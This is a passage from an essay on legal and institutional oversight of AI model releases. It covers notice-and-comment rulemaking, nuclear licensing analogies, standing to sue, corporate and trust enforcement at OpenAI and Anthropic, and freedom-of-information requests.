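Courts require an agency to disclose the data it relied on and to answer significant comments, though the text of the Act barely suggests either requirement. *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977) involved both. The Food and Drug Administration had required processors to heat smoked fish enough to prevent botulism, and commenters warned that the heat would make smoked whitefish unsaleable. The agency did not answer that objection, and it did not disclose the scientific studies behind the rule in time for public comment. A federal appeals court refused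 to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote in 2008 that the disclosure requirement had a weak basis in the Act, but lower courts still apply it.

Disclosure would matter a good deal for AI models. If an agency proposed criteria for releasing them, outside biologists could check the tests behind the criteria and might find gaps in them. But the agency would have to withhold some test results because they would also help a weapon-maker.

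An agency may revise its proposal after reading the comments, as long as the final rule is what courts call a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. If the changes go further than commenters could have expected, the agency has to start again with a new notice. This gives agencies a reason to settle nearly everything before they publish the first notice.

### Rules made without comment

An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause" if it finds the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must include that finding and brief reasons in the rule itself (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Obvious cases include an aircraft defect that could soon cause a crash and a spelling correction, but agencies skip the procedure more often than such cases would suggest. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had published no proposal for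 about 35% of major rules issued from 2003 to 2010, most often citing good cause.

The Act also exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. An agency could plausibly put a rule about AI and biological weapons in that category. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises on agency procedure, recommended that Congress confine the exemption to matters that an executive order requires agencies to keep secret. Congress has not done so. ACUS also urged agencies to take comments voluntarily on exempt matters, which they have always been free to do.

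Agencies' guidance on how they read the law or intend to use their discretion is also exempt, as are rules about their own procedure. Guidance is not legally binding, but a company that needs the agency's approval will rarely ignore it. Procedural rules can matter just as much. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues a construction permit for a power reactor, even if nobody objects. After losing a lawsuit in 1971, the commission's predecessor required the officer presiding over such hearings to weigh the environmental costs and benefits and decide whether the permit should issue. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) deleted that requirement without asking for comments, because the commission considered it procedural. The commission reasoned that the statute requires a hearing but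 no particular findings. It may well be right about the law, but people living near a proposed reactor would probably have had views on what the hearing should decide.

### A hearing on one licence

Notice and comment applies to rules because too many people are affected to hear each one individually. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), after Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing the owners. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice, and they are protected by their power over those who make the rule. He distinguished an earlier case in which owners were entitled to a hearing because there were few of them and officials had assessed each on individual grounds.

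The commission decides each reactor licence individually. Under section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, it must grant a hearing on request to "any person whose interest may be affected" and admit that person as a party. The commission's regulations narrow this right considerably. To get a hearing, a person must submit a "contention" with enough information to show a genuine dispute about a material issue of law or fact, so a general fear of radiation is not enough.

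The U.S. Supreme Court decided *NRC v. Texas* (2025) on the difference between commenting on a licence application and being a party to the proceeding. In 2018 a company applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to store spent nuclear fuel in Andrews County, West Texas. Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the region, asked to intervene as a party. The commission's licensing board heard two days of argument on this and other petitions and rejected Fasken's request. Fasken and a Texas state agency also commented on the draft environmental statement, and the agency reported "significant unease with the public". The commission granted a 40-year licence in September 2021.

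Texas and Fasken sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them six to three because only a party can challenge a licence, and sending comments does not make anyone a party. Fasken could challenge the commission's refusal to let it intervene, but it had already done so and lost. The commission therefore decides who may later sue over the result when it decides whom to admit to the hearing, though a court can review that decision.

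### Would an AI release be a rule or a licence?

A decision to release an AI model resembles a licensing decision because it concerns one applicant and one product, and depends on the results of particular tests. Nuclear licensing traditionally had two stages, a construction permit and then an operating licence, which correspond roughly to training a model and releasing it. The analogy is weaker for training. Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour before construction, but nobody can test a model before it is trained, so an objector at that stage would have little evidence to dispute.

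If a release is treated as a licence, it is hard to decide who may ask for a hearing. For reactor licences, the commission generally presumes that people within 50 miles have a sufficient interest. But the risk from a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon isn't limited to people near a particular place. The agency would have to admit everybody if being at risk were enough, and might admit nobody if it required a special risk. A release is closer to Holmes's general rule in the number of people it affects.

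*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that everyone should have a part in governing AI because everyone will feel its impact. That is a good argument for hearing the public somewhere, but it does not establish that they should be heard on every model. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, looks to drug regulation, where the Food and Drug Administration must approve each product before it can be sold. The agency does not normally invite public comments on individual drug applications, which are full of trade secrets, but it can take difficult cases to an advisory committee of outside experts, whose meetings include time for the public to speak.

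The most workable arrangement would probably be for an agency to take comments on the general criteria (which dangerous abilities count, how to test for them, and how good the safeguards must be) and then hold a short hearing on whether a particular model meets them. AI companies already have such criteria, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but no law required either company to publish a draft first.

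### What comments change

The value of consultation depends on whether agencies change their minds in response. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared whether commenters wanted more or less regulation with the direction in which the final rule moved. Only business commenters had a significant influence on the final rules, and their influence grew with their share of the comments.

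Susan Yackee's *Sweet-talking the fourth branch*, which covered 1,444 interest-group comments on 40 rules, found that comments often change the rule an agency finally adopts. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee 2006) used the same data and found that groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. The people who benefit from this influence are often those the agency is supposed to regulate.

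This may be because agencies favour business, or because businesses can pay lawyers and engineers to write comments that an agency can use. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found support for the second explanation in *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy* (2005). Cuéllar, then a law professor at Stanford and, since January 2026, a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, analysed thousands of comments on three federal rules, about financial privacy, nuclear regulation and campaign finance. Agencies were more likely to accept suggestions from sophisticated comments, even after he controlled for who had sent them. Members of the public wrote much less sophisticated comments than interest groups did, but they nearly always raised concerns relevant to the agency's legal task, including some that no interest group had raised.

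The financial rule is the starkest of Cuéllar's examples. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress told the Treasury to write rules for sharing customers' financial information with law enforcement. In an early draft of the article, Cuéllar (2004) reported that more than 70% of the comments came from individuals worried about privacy. The Treasury did not mention privacy when it explained the final rule, but it did make several administrative changes in response to businesses and their representatives. The duty to answer significant comments evidently gave the individuals little protection, perhaps because none of them had written an objection detailed enough to worry an agency's lawyers.

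As a remedy, a later version, from September 2004, proposed that an agency convene a small group of citizens, chosen by lot or from unrepresented people affected by the rule. A lawyer acting as a "regulatory public defender" would present the group's views to the agency. This seems better suited to a technical decision about AI than collecting more comments. A large number of comments can mean very little. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake.

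More recent evidence is consistent with Cuéllar's. James Goodwin and a co-author at the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, analysed over 52,000 comments on five climate and energy rules and concluded that the process fails to engage many individuals. In a related article, Holm and Goodwin (2025) say that the Biden administration's attempts to reform public participation tacitly assumed this failure. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that, in the rules it examined, all with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the substance did so much less often.

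Three nuclear rules from 2026 are examples of such changes. The first lets companies applying for reactor licences reuse test data from government demonstration projects. It drew nearly 140 distinct submissions, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy bodies were among the sceptics, some of whom feared weaker safety standards. The commission kept the policy but clarified the rule by adding a subsection stating that the standards had not changed.

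The rule on contested hearings changed more. The commission had proposed to make objectors argue the merits of their case before it decided whether to admit them, and to stop non-lawyers from representing organisations. It dropped both proposals, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden* had asked it to drop the first but keep the second, so even a group that supported faster hearings got only half of what it requested.

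Comments can also weaken protection. The proposed version of Part 53, a new licensing framework for advanced reactors, required operators to keep the public's radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the final version dropped this requirement in response to comments. But the President had already ordered the commission to reconsider that principle, so the comments may not have been the real cause.

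These studies and examples concern the formal comment period, but much of the persuasion happens outside it. In 1992 Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, compared notice and comment to Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that happens elsewhere. Interest groups lobby agencies before a proposal exists, and *Democratizing Rule Development* (2021) stresses how little is known about who takes part at that stage. They also lobby the White House, where the Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

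Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies respond more to coalitions that include different kinds of organisation. A joint comment from biologists, insurers and hospital managers might therefore have more influence than a thousand identical emails.

### The cost in time

The standard objection to this procedure is that it slows agencies down or stops them from making rules at all, a problem administrative lawyers call "ossification". Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that defeats in court had pushed NHTSA, the road-safety agency in *State Farm*, away from writing safety standards and towards recalling defective cars already on the road.

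Case studies like this one are persuasive but tend to feature rules that went badly. Yackee and Yackee tested the claim on much larger sets of rules. In 2010 they reported that procedural requirements did not generally stop federal agencies from issuing many rules fairly quickly. Two years later they examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990 and again found little sign of serious or widespread ossification. Richard Pierce, an administrative law professor, replied that most of that department's rules were routine, while the claim had always been about the few that are expensive and bitterly contested. His objection is strong here because a rule about releasing AI models would certainly be contested.

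Nuclear regulation offers some evidence on each side. In 2019 Congress ordered the framework that became Part 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026), and the commission finished it in March 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* notes that this was 21 months early, so the statutory schedule allowed almost nine years. Contested licensing hearings have been slow too. The commission told The Vanguard USA that they often took years (*NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026).

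But much of that delay came from how the commission arranged its hearings. Under the new rules, which apply to proceedings announced from 3 December 2026, a hearing begins soon after the commission admits a dispute, without waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. The National Law Review reports that the commission expects most hearings to end within about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six. Commission staff estimated that the original proposal would save about $9 million a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares details on proposed rules to streamline hearing timelines*. The faster schedule may put objectors at a disadvantage, because they will have to start arguing before they can read the staff's finished analysis.

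A dangerous activity usually continues while an agency writes a safety rule for it, but it can't begin while the agency hears objections to its licence. Delay is therefore a much better argument against taking comment on safety rules than against holding hearings on releases. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing the model's "Critical" cyber rating, so a 30-day comment period would have delayed the release by about a month. That would have cost OpenAI money and kept a useful product from its customers, but both losses are recoverable.

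### Who chooses the people on the board

Private bodies can consult the public even when they are not required to. Meta's Oversight Board invites public comments on its cases, and in 2023 Anthropic took part in a project that asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Neither consultation was about whether to release a dangerous model.

In England, courts can hold a public body to its promise to consult. In 2003 the government promised to hold the fullest public consultation before backing new nuclear power stations. When it backed them in 2006, Greenpeace sued, and in 2007 the High Court ruled that the consultation had been seriously flawed and the decision was unlawful. The government consulted again and backed new stations again in 2008. A member of the public would have no comparable claim against an AI company that had promised to consult them.

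Outsiders learn the name of a proposed agency head before the appointment, but they learn the name of a new Long-Term Benefit Trust trustee afterwards. When the President nominates a nuclear commissioner, a Senate committee can question the nominee in public, and opponents have some weeks to write to senators, although senators often confirm poor nominees anyway. The Trust's trustees choose their own successors, according to Anthropic "in consultation with Anthropic". The announcement of Cuéllar's appointment included a welcome from Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and also reported that two founding trustees had completed their terms.

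Consulting Anthropic is useful because the company can say what expertise the Trust lacks. But it also gives the company a say in choosing its own overseers, and because the details are not public, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic only suggests candidates or can in effect reject them. Cuéllar is an encouraging choice in this respect because he co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, which published a draft report and took public comments before finishing it.

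### Outsiders and the OpenAI restructuring

OpenAI's change of structure is the best example of outsiders reaching a mission board before it had finished deciding. In December 2024 the company announced a plan under which its nonprofit would own shares in a new public benefit corporation but no longer control the business. Outsiders had no formal way to comment on the plan, so they looked for someone who could stop it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware potentially had that power because they supervised the nonprofit.

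Dozens of California charities and labour groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates sent an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control. Twelve former employees also tried to submit their views to the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI appointed its own commission to consult community groups, but the commission's subject was how the nonprofit should spend its money.

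In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta's office investigated the first plan and then the revised one over a year and a half, and negotiated extensively. Bonta said the resulting concessions ensured that charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose, that safety would be a priority and that OpenAI would stay in California.

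The change between the two plans is documented, but its cause is harder to establish. The letters, the official investigations and Musk's lawsuit all put pressure on OpenAI in the same direction at the same time, and OpenAI had good reason to credit civic leaders instead of a hostile litigant. The letters probably mattered most by showing two elected officials that many people cared about the outcome. Some of the charities had also wanted the nonprofit's assets moved to an independent charity, which did not happen.

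The process also lacked most of what makes notice and comment useful. OpenAI did not have to disclose the valuations behind its plan, and nobody had to answer the objections. The attorneys general negotiated in private and do not appear to have published the terms for comment before agreeing to them.

Anthropic's critics have an even weaker position, because Anthropic was never a charity and did not have to satisfy an attorney general before changing its share structure. When it created the founders' Class F share, the public could read about it in the prospectus and decide whether to buy stock.

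## Who can take the decision to court?

An agency that dismisses an objection may have to answer it in court. A federal court can't decide for itself whether the model in the release example is safe, but it can block the agency's approval. Very few people can challenge a mission board's decision in court, and most of them are investors or state officials.

### What the court reads and what it can order

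A lawsuit against an agency rarely involves a trial. The judges read the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a Memphis park without explaining why, and his lawyers produced affidavits to justify the approval once the lawsuit began. The Supreme Court refused to rely on the affidavits and told the lower court to examine the full record, and the motorway was never built through the park.

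In the release example, the record would include the company's test results and any warnings from outside experts, though agencies usually leave out internal drafts and advice. The challenger's lawyers would probably see the dangerous details only under a court order to keep them secret.

If the decision was unlawful or unreasoned, the court normally sets it aside and sends the matter back to the agency. Sometimes it sends the decision back but leaves it in force while the agency reconsiders. Since *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington has chosen between the two by weighing how serious the agency's mistake was against the disruption that setting the decision aside would cause.

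Neither order helps much once a company has published a dangerous model, because people will have copied it. The power to suspend a decision while the case continues therefore matters more here. The APA lets courts do this where it is necessary "to prevent irreparable injury". In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that a challenger seeking an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible, and courts apply much the same test when they suspend agency decisions. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that courts had traditionally accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the rest of the case was strong. Her approach suits catastrophic risk better, because even a 1% chance of an engineered epidemic is a very good reason to wait.

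Courts can also suspend protective decisions. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), states and companies persuaded the Supreme Court to suspend a federal plan against smog that drifts across state lines, because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer an important comment.

### A small chance of an enormous harm

A challenger first needs standing. A federal court will hear only plaintiffs who have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a court order could remedy. A company that the agency turns down meets this test easily, but people who fear the product have more trouble. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion sued the Food and Drug Administration for relaxing its conditions on an abortion drug. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they had no standing, since they did not prescribe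 or take the drug and its supposed effects on them were too speculative.

When the injury is a risk, courts have to decide how large the risk must be for someone to sue over it. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington considered an environmental group's challenge to a federal rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The court first dismissed the case because it thought the danger to any one person was trivial. It then changed its mind and held that a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000 was enough, because it implied that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would get cancer.

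The same court was stricter a year later in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA*, a case about a standard for tyre-pressure monitors. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge there, wrote that a plaintiff must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. Suppose releasing the model raised each American's yearly chance of dying in an engineered epidemic from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. The risk would be five times as high, and across 340 million people the increase would mean 13,600 expected deaths a year. But each plaintiff's chance of dying would still be tiny, and a court could dismiss the case for that reason.

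Suing through a large association might not help. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to infer from an organisation's size that a decision would injure some of its members, and required the organisation to identify them. The inference in the methyl bromide case also depends on many small, independent risks. Among half a million members, a few extra skin cancers are close to certain. An epidemic would probably hurt a great many members or none, so the association could not say that the release would injure even one.

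Another weakness of a lawsuit over an AI model is that the harm would come through someone else's crime. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said it was reluctant to find standing when the claimed injury depends on guesses about what third parties will do.

Opponents of nuclear power have sometimes established standing by pointing to an injury smaller but more certain than a catastrophic accident. *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) was a challenge to the federal cap on what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, then $560 million. The Court based the neighbours' standing on everyday effects of the plants, including warm water in nearby lakes and small releases of radiation. It did not decide whether the risk of an accident would also have given them standing, and it upheld the cap. An AI model's data centre may have neighbours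 with similar complaints, but blocking the model's release would not obviously resolve them. Lawsuits over a particle collider and engineered bacteria have also tested the standing rules, with different results.

English courts are more willing to hear such challenges. In 1993 the High Court let Greenpeace challenge permits for radioactive discharges from Sellafield, a nuclear site in Cumbria, partly because about 2,500 of its supporters lived in the area, but Greenpeace lost the case. The European Union's courts have been stricter. In 1995 three residents of French Polynesia asked them to suspend a European Commission decision that had left France free to continue nuclear tests there. The president of the Court of First Instance refused because the tests affected the three no differently from anyone else who lived there.

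### Predictions at the frontier of science

A challenger with standing may still lose because judges are reluctant to second-guess scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that required licensing boards to assume that buried reactor waste would never escape. The United States had no permanent repository for that waste, and still has none. The commission had admitted that its assumption was uncertain, but thought the uncertainty too small to affect the licensing of any one plant. It also noted that it had overstated other releases. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

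Eighteen days later the same Court decided *State Farm* and rejected NHTSA's reasoning about seatbelts. The judges could follow a survey of drivers, but they had no independent way to tell whether a salt bed would hold waste for thousands of years. This is understandable, but it means courts examine an agency's reasoning more closely when the evidence is good than when hardly anyone knows what will happen. Forecasts about what a new AI model could help people do will usually be that uncertain.

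The best defence of *Baltimore Gas* is that a judge who rejected the commission's guess would have to replace it with a worse one. Courts still intervene when an agency leaves something out. In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the Washington appeals court set aside the commission's later findings on spent fuel because the commission had not considered what would happen if nobody ever built a repository, and had concluded that fires in storage pools were unlikely without examining how bad they would be. The court held that an agency may skip examining an event's consequences only if its probability is effectively zero. The commission stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years while it did the missing analysis, and in 2016 the court upheld the revised findings.

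Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted any reasonable interpretation that an agency gave to an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this, and judges must now find the best reading themselves. But the Supreme Court noted that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires deference to agencies on facts and policy, and that Congress can give an agency discretion by using a word such as "reasonable".

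If a statute allowed the agency to approve only models without an "unreasonable risk", a court would decide for itself how much discretion that phrase gives the agency, but would still defer to the agency's reading of the test results. The change makes it easier for a company to argue that an old statute doesn't cover AI at all, and for a resident to argue that the agency has read its own duties too narrowly.

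### When an agency does nothing

*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) arose when death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, which the agency had never approved as a safe and effective use. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. Justice William Rehnquist compared such a decision to a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges. He reasoned that an agency has to decide how to spend limited resources, and that it does not coerce anyone when it refuses to act, although a refusal can still leave people without the protection the agency was supposed to provide.

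A court can still review a refusal if the statute tells the agency when it must act, and the Supreme Court has left open whether courts can do so when an agency has in effect abandoned its responsibilities. Courts also treat refusing a petition for a new rule differently from refusing to enforce an existing one. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court found the Environmental Protection Agency's reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from cars inadequate, though it called this kind of review extremely limited. A court can also order an agency to stop delaying. In 1983, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. gave the Occupational Safety and Health Administration 30 days to propose a rule on ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas used to sterilise hospital equipment.

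How much *Heckler* matters for AI depends on how Congress writes the statute. If a company needs a licence before it can release a model, the model stays off the market while the agency does nothing. But if the company may release it unless the agency objects, the agency can allow the release by doing nothing, and probably no one can sue.

### What agencies do after they lose

When a court sends a decision back to an agency, it does not usually dictate the new one, so the agency can often reach the same result with a better explanation, as the SEC did after *Chenery*. In *To the Chevron Station* (1990), Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott studied federal appeals court decisions from several years between 1965 and 1988. They found that challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of the cases that courts sent back.

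This result is better than cynics would expect, but the sample covered all kinds of agency business and may be a poor guide to cases about a reactor or an AI model. The result also leaves out the value of delay. Two years without new reactor licences were costly for the industry, but if the objectors had been right about the pools, the delay would have been useful whatever the commission decided.

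### Thirty billion dollars or two million

Only stockholders can enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, and section 367 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires plaintiffs to together own at least 2% of the company's shares when they sue. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion at its offering price, which would make a 2% stake worth about $30 billion. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), the seven co-founders own about 10% between them, so even an average founder could not have met that threshold alone.

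The threshold is much lower for a company listed on a national stock exchange. Its stockholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, $2 million is one part in 750,000, or 24,097 shares at the offering price of $83. Two hundred people with $10,000 in shares each could sue together. OpenAI had not listed when Anthropic debuted, so the 2% rule still applied to it. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports a valuation of $852 billion, so OpenAI's stockholders would need shares worth about $17 billion.

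Anthropic's listing therefore made it far easier to sue the directors but hardly easier to win, because section 365's lenient test still applies. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance the three interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty. Delaware companies can protect their directors from damages for that failure, so a court order is the more realistic aim.

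CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) reports that very few court decisions explain how this law applies. One from earlier that year freed PBC boards from the ordinary duty to get the best reasonable price when they sell the company. The explainer also says that OpenAI Group's charter requires its board to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. Few investors have a reason to sue over this clause, because it puts stockholders' interests aside. A stockholder who did sue might argue that the lawsuit does not enforce the balancing duty, so the 2% threshold does not apply.

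### Charities and purpose trusts

Attorneys general can sue a charity for neglecting its purpose. California law also allows the charity's own directors and a few others to sue, including private people who have the attorney general's permission. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, so the state is evidently willing to take the company to court.

One drawback of leaving enforcement to an elected official is that the official can also settle or relax an earlier settlement. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made a stock market listing difficult, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement. A resident who disliked the new terms could complain but would probably have no right to challenge them in court.

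The rules for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exclude the public more explicitly. Under Delaware's statute on purpose trusts, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a trust can name people to enforce it and give them the exclusive right to do so. Otherwise, someone with an interest in the trust's purpose can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to appoint an enforcer, but a "general public interest" is not enough. An earlier version, from the Delaware General Assembly, applied the same exclusion to trusts for the care of animals. The exclusion makes sense for those trusts, but Anthropic's trust is supposed to benefit humanity, and most people have only a general public interest in it.

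A 2012 version of a related Delaware provision, published by Justia, also lets the person who set up a trust enforce it. That adds little here, because the company and its long-standing stockholders can already enforce the Trust. The statute does favour the public in making an enforcer a fiduciary unless the trust agreement provides otherwise, so a stockholder should not use the power simply to raise the share price.

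The stockholders may also have had an easier option than enforcement. The Trust's lawyers wrote in their 2023 account for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. Fortune described a paper that says investors can terminate it. If that power still exists, it is presumably in the unpublished trust agreement.

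English law would not allow most trusts of this kind. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* traces the rule to an early nineteenth-century judgment by William Grant: "There must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance". Charities are exempt because the Attorney General can enforce their purposes. Delaware solved the same problem by allowing a trust's terms to specify who can enforce it.

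### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the most serious attempt so far to make a court decide whether an AI company had betrayed its mission. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He now controls xAI, a competitor. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. He alleged that they had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business and had enriched themselves at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

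Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he also wanted the court to undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring before trial, and OpenAI completed it that October. Two attorneys general had already accepted the new structure by the time the case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026.

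The trial lasted three weeks and included evidence on the merits. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company, which had made the nonprofit very rich. But on 18 May the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, with November 2021 for a third claim, presumably the one against Microsoft. Musk said he did not understand what was happening until 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early decisions should have known much sooner.

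So the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise, or whether a donor in Musk's position could enforce it. Time limits are a particular problem when an organisation drifts from its mission over several years, because the deadline may pass before a donor has enough evidence to prove the case. California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue, which is another reason why that office matters more than any private plaintiff.

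Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but no public report seems to confirm that he has filed the appeal about the charity. An appeal that reached the court during the summer was in a separate case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

### What one resident could do

Suppose a woman in Oakland thinks the model in the release example could start an epidemic. If a federal agency had approved the release, she could sue under the APA. She might well lose on standing, but a judge would have to consider her argument, and a better-placed plaintiff, such as a state that runs hospitals, could try the same claim. If a mission board had approved the release, she could write to the attorney general. She could also buy Anthropic shares and look for other stockholders to join her. But in a suit on the company's behalf, Delaware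 normally requires the plaintiff to have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so she would have to buy shares before the board approved the release.

If the model did help someone kill her family, she would have a better claim against the company than against the agency. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence but excludes decisions that involve policy judgment, as most approvals do. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and the Supreme Court let his family argue that officials had licensed it without safety data that the law required them to obtain.

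The company has no such immunity, and a federal licence does not necessarily protect it. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court held that federal nuclear regulation did not prevent a jury from awarding $10 million in punitive damages over plutonium contamination. The resident would still have to prove that the company was careless or its product defective, that the killer had relied on this model, and that the crime was foreseeable enough to hold the company responsible. Her claim would be against the company, since directors are usually liable only if they took part in the wrong, and trustees who only choose directors are even less likely to be liable. If thousands of other families had the same claim, even a very rich company might be unable to pay.

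She could also ask a state court to stop the release in advance as a nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with people's land or with the public's safety. For a public nuisance, she would normally need to show an injury different in kind from everyone else's, and for a private one, an interference with her own property. Both would be hard to show in an epidemic. Courts also want strong evidence before they stop something that has not yet hurt anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site and dig up the waste because experts had shown that the waste would very probably escape.

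Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the test too strict. He argued that the more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability a court should require before intervening. Under his approach, a 1% chance of an epidemic might justify an injunction where a 1% chance of a bad smell would not. The resident would still have to prove that the chance was 1%, and the company would have most of the evidence.

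## What can outsiders find out?

To prove her case, the Oakland resident would need the model's test results, and probably a record of what went wrong in earlier tests. She could request them from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but a mission board could ignore her request.

### Asking an agency for its records

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, requesters can be foreigners or rival companies and don't have to say why they want the records. The agency has 20 working days to decide what it will release, or 30 in unusual circumstances. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. The judge reviews the refusal afresh and can read the disputed documents in private, and the agency has to prove that an exemption applies. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably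 separate. Since 2016, the agency has also generally had to foresee some harm from releasing a document before relying on an exemption.

Federal agencies often miss the deadline for answering requests. They received about 1.5 million in fiscal year 2024 and ended the year with more than 250,000 overdue. A complicated request can take years, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model.

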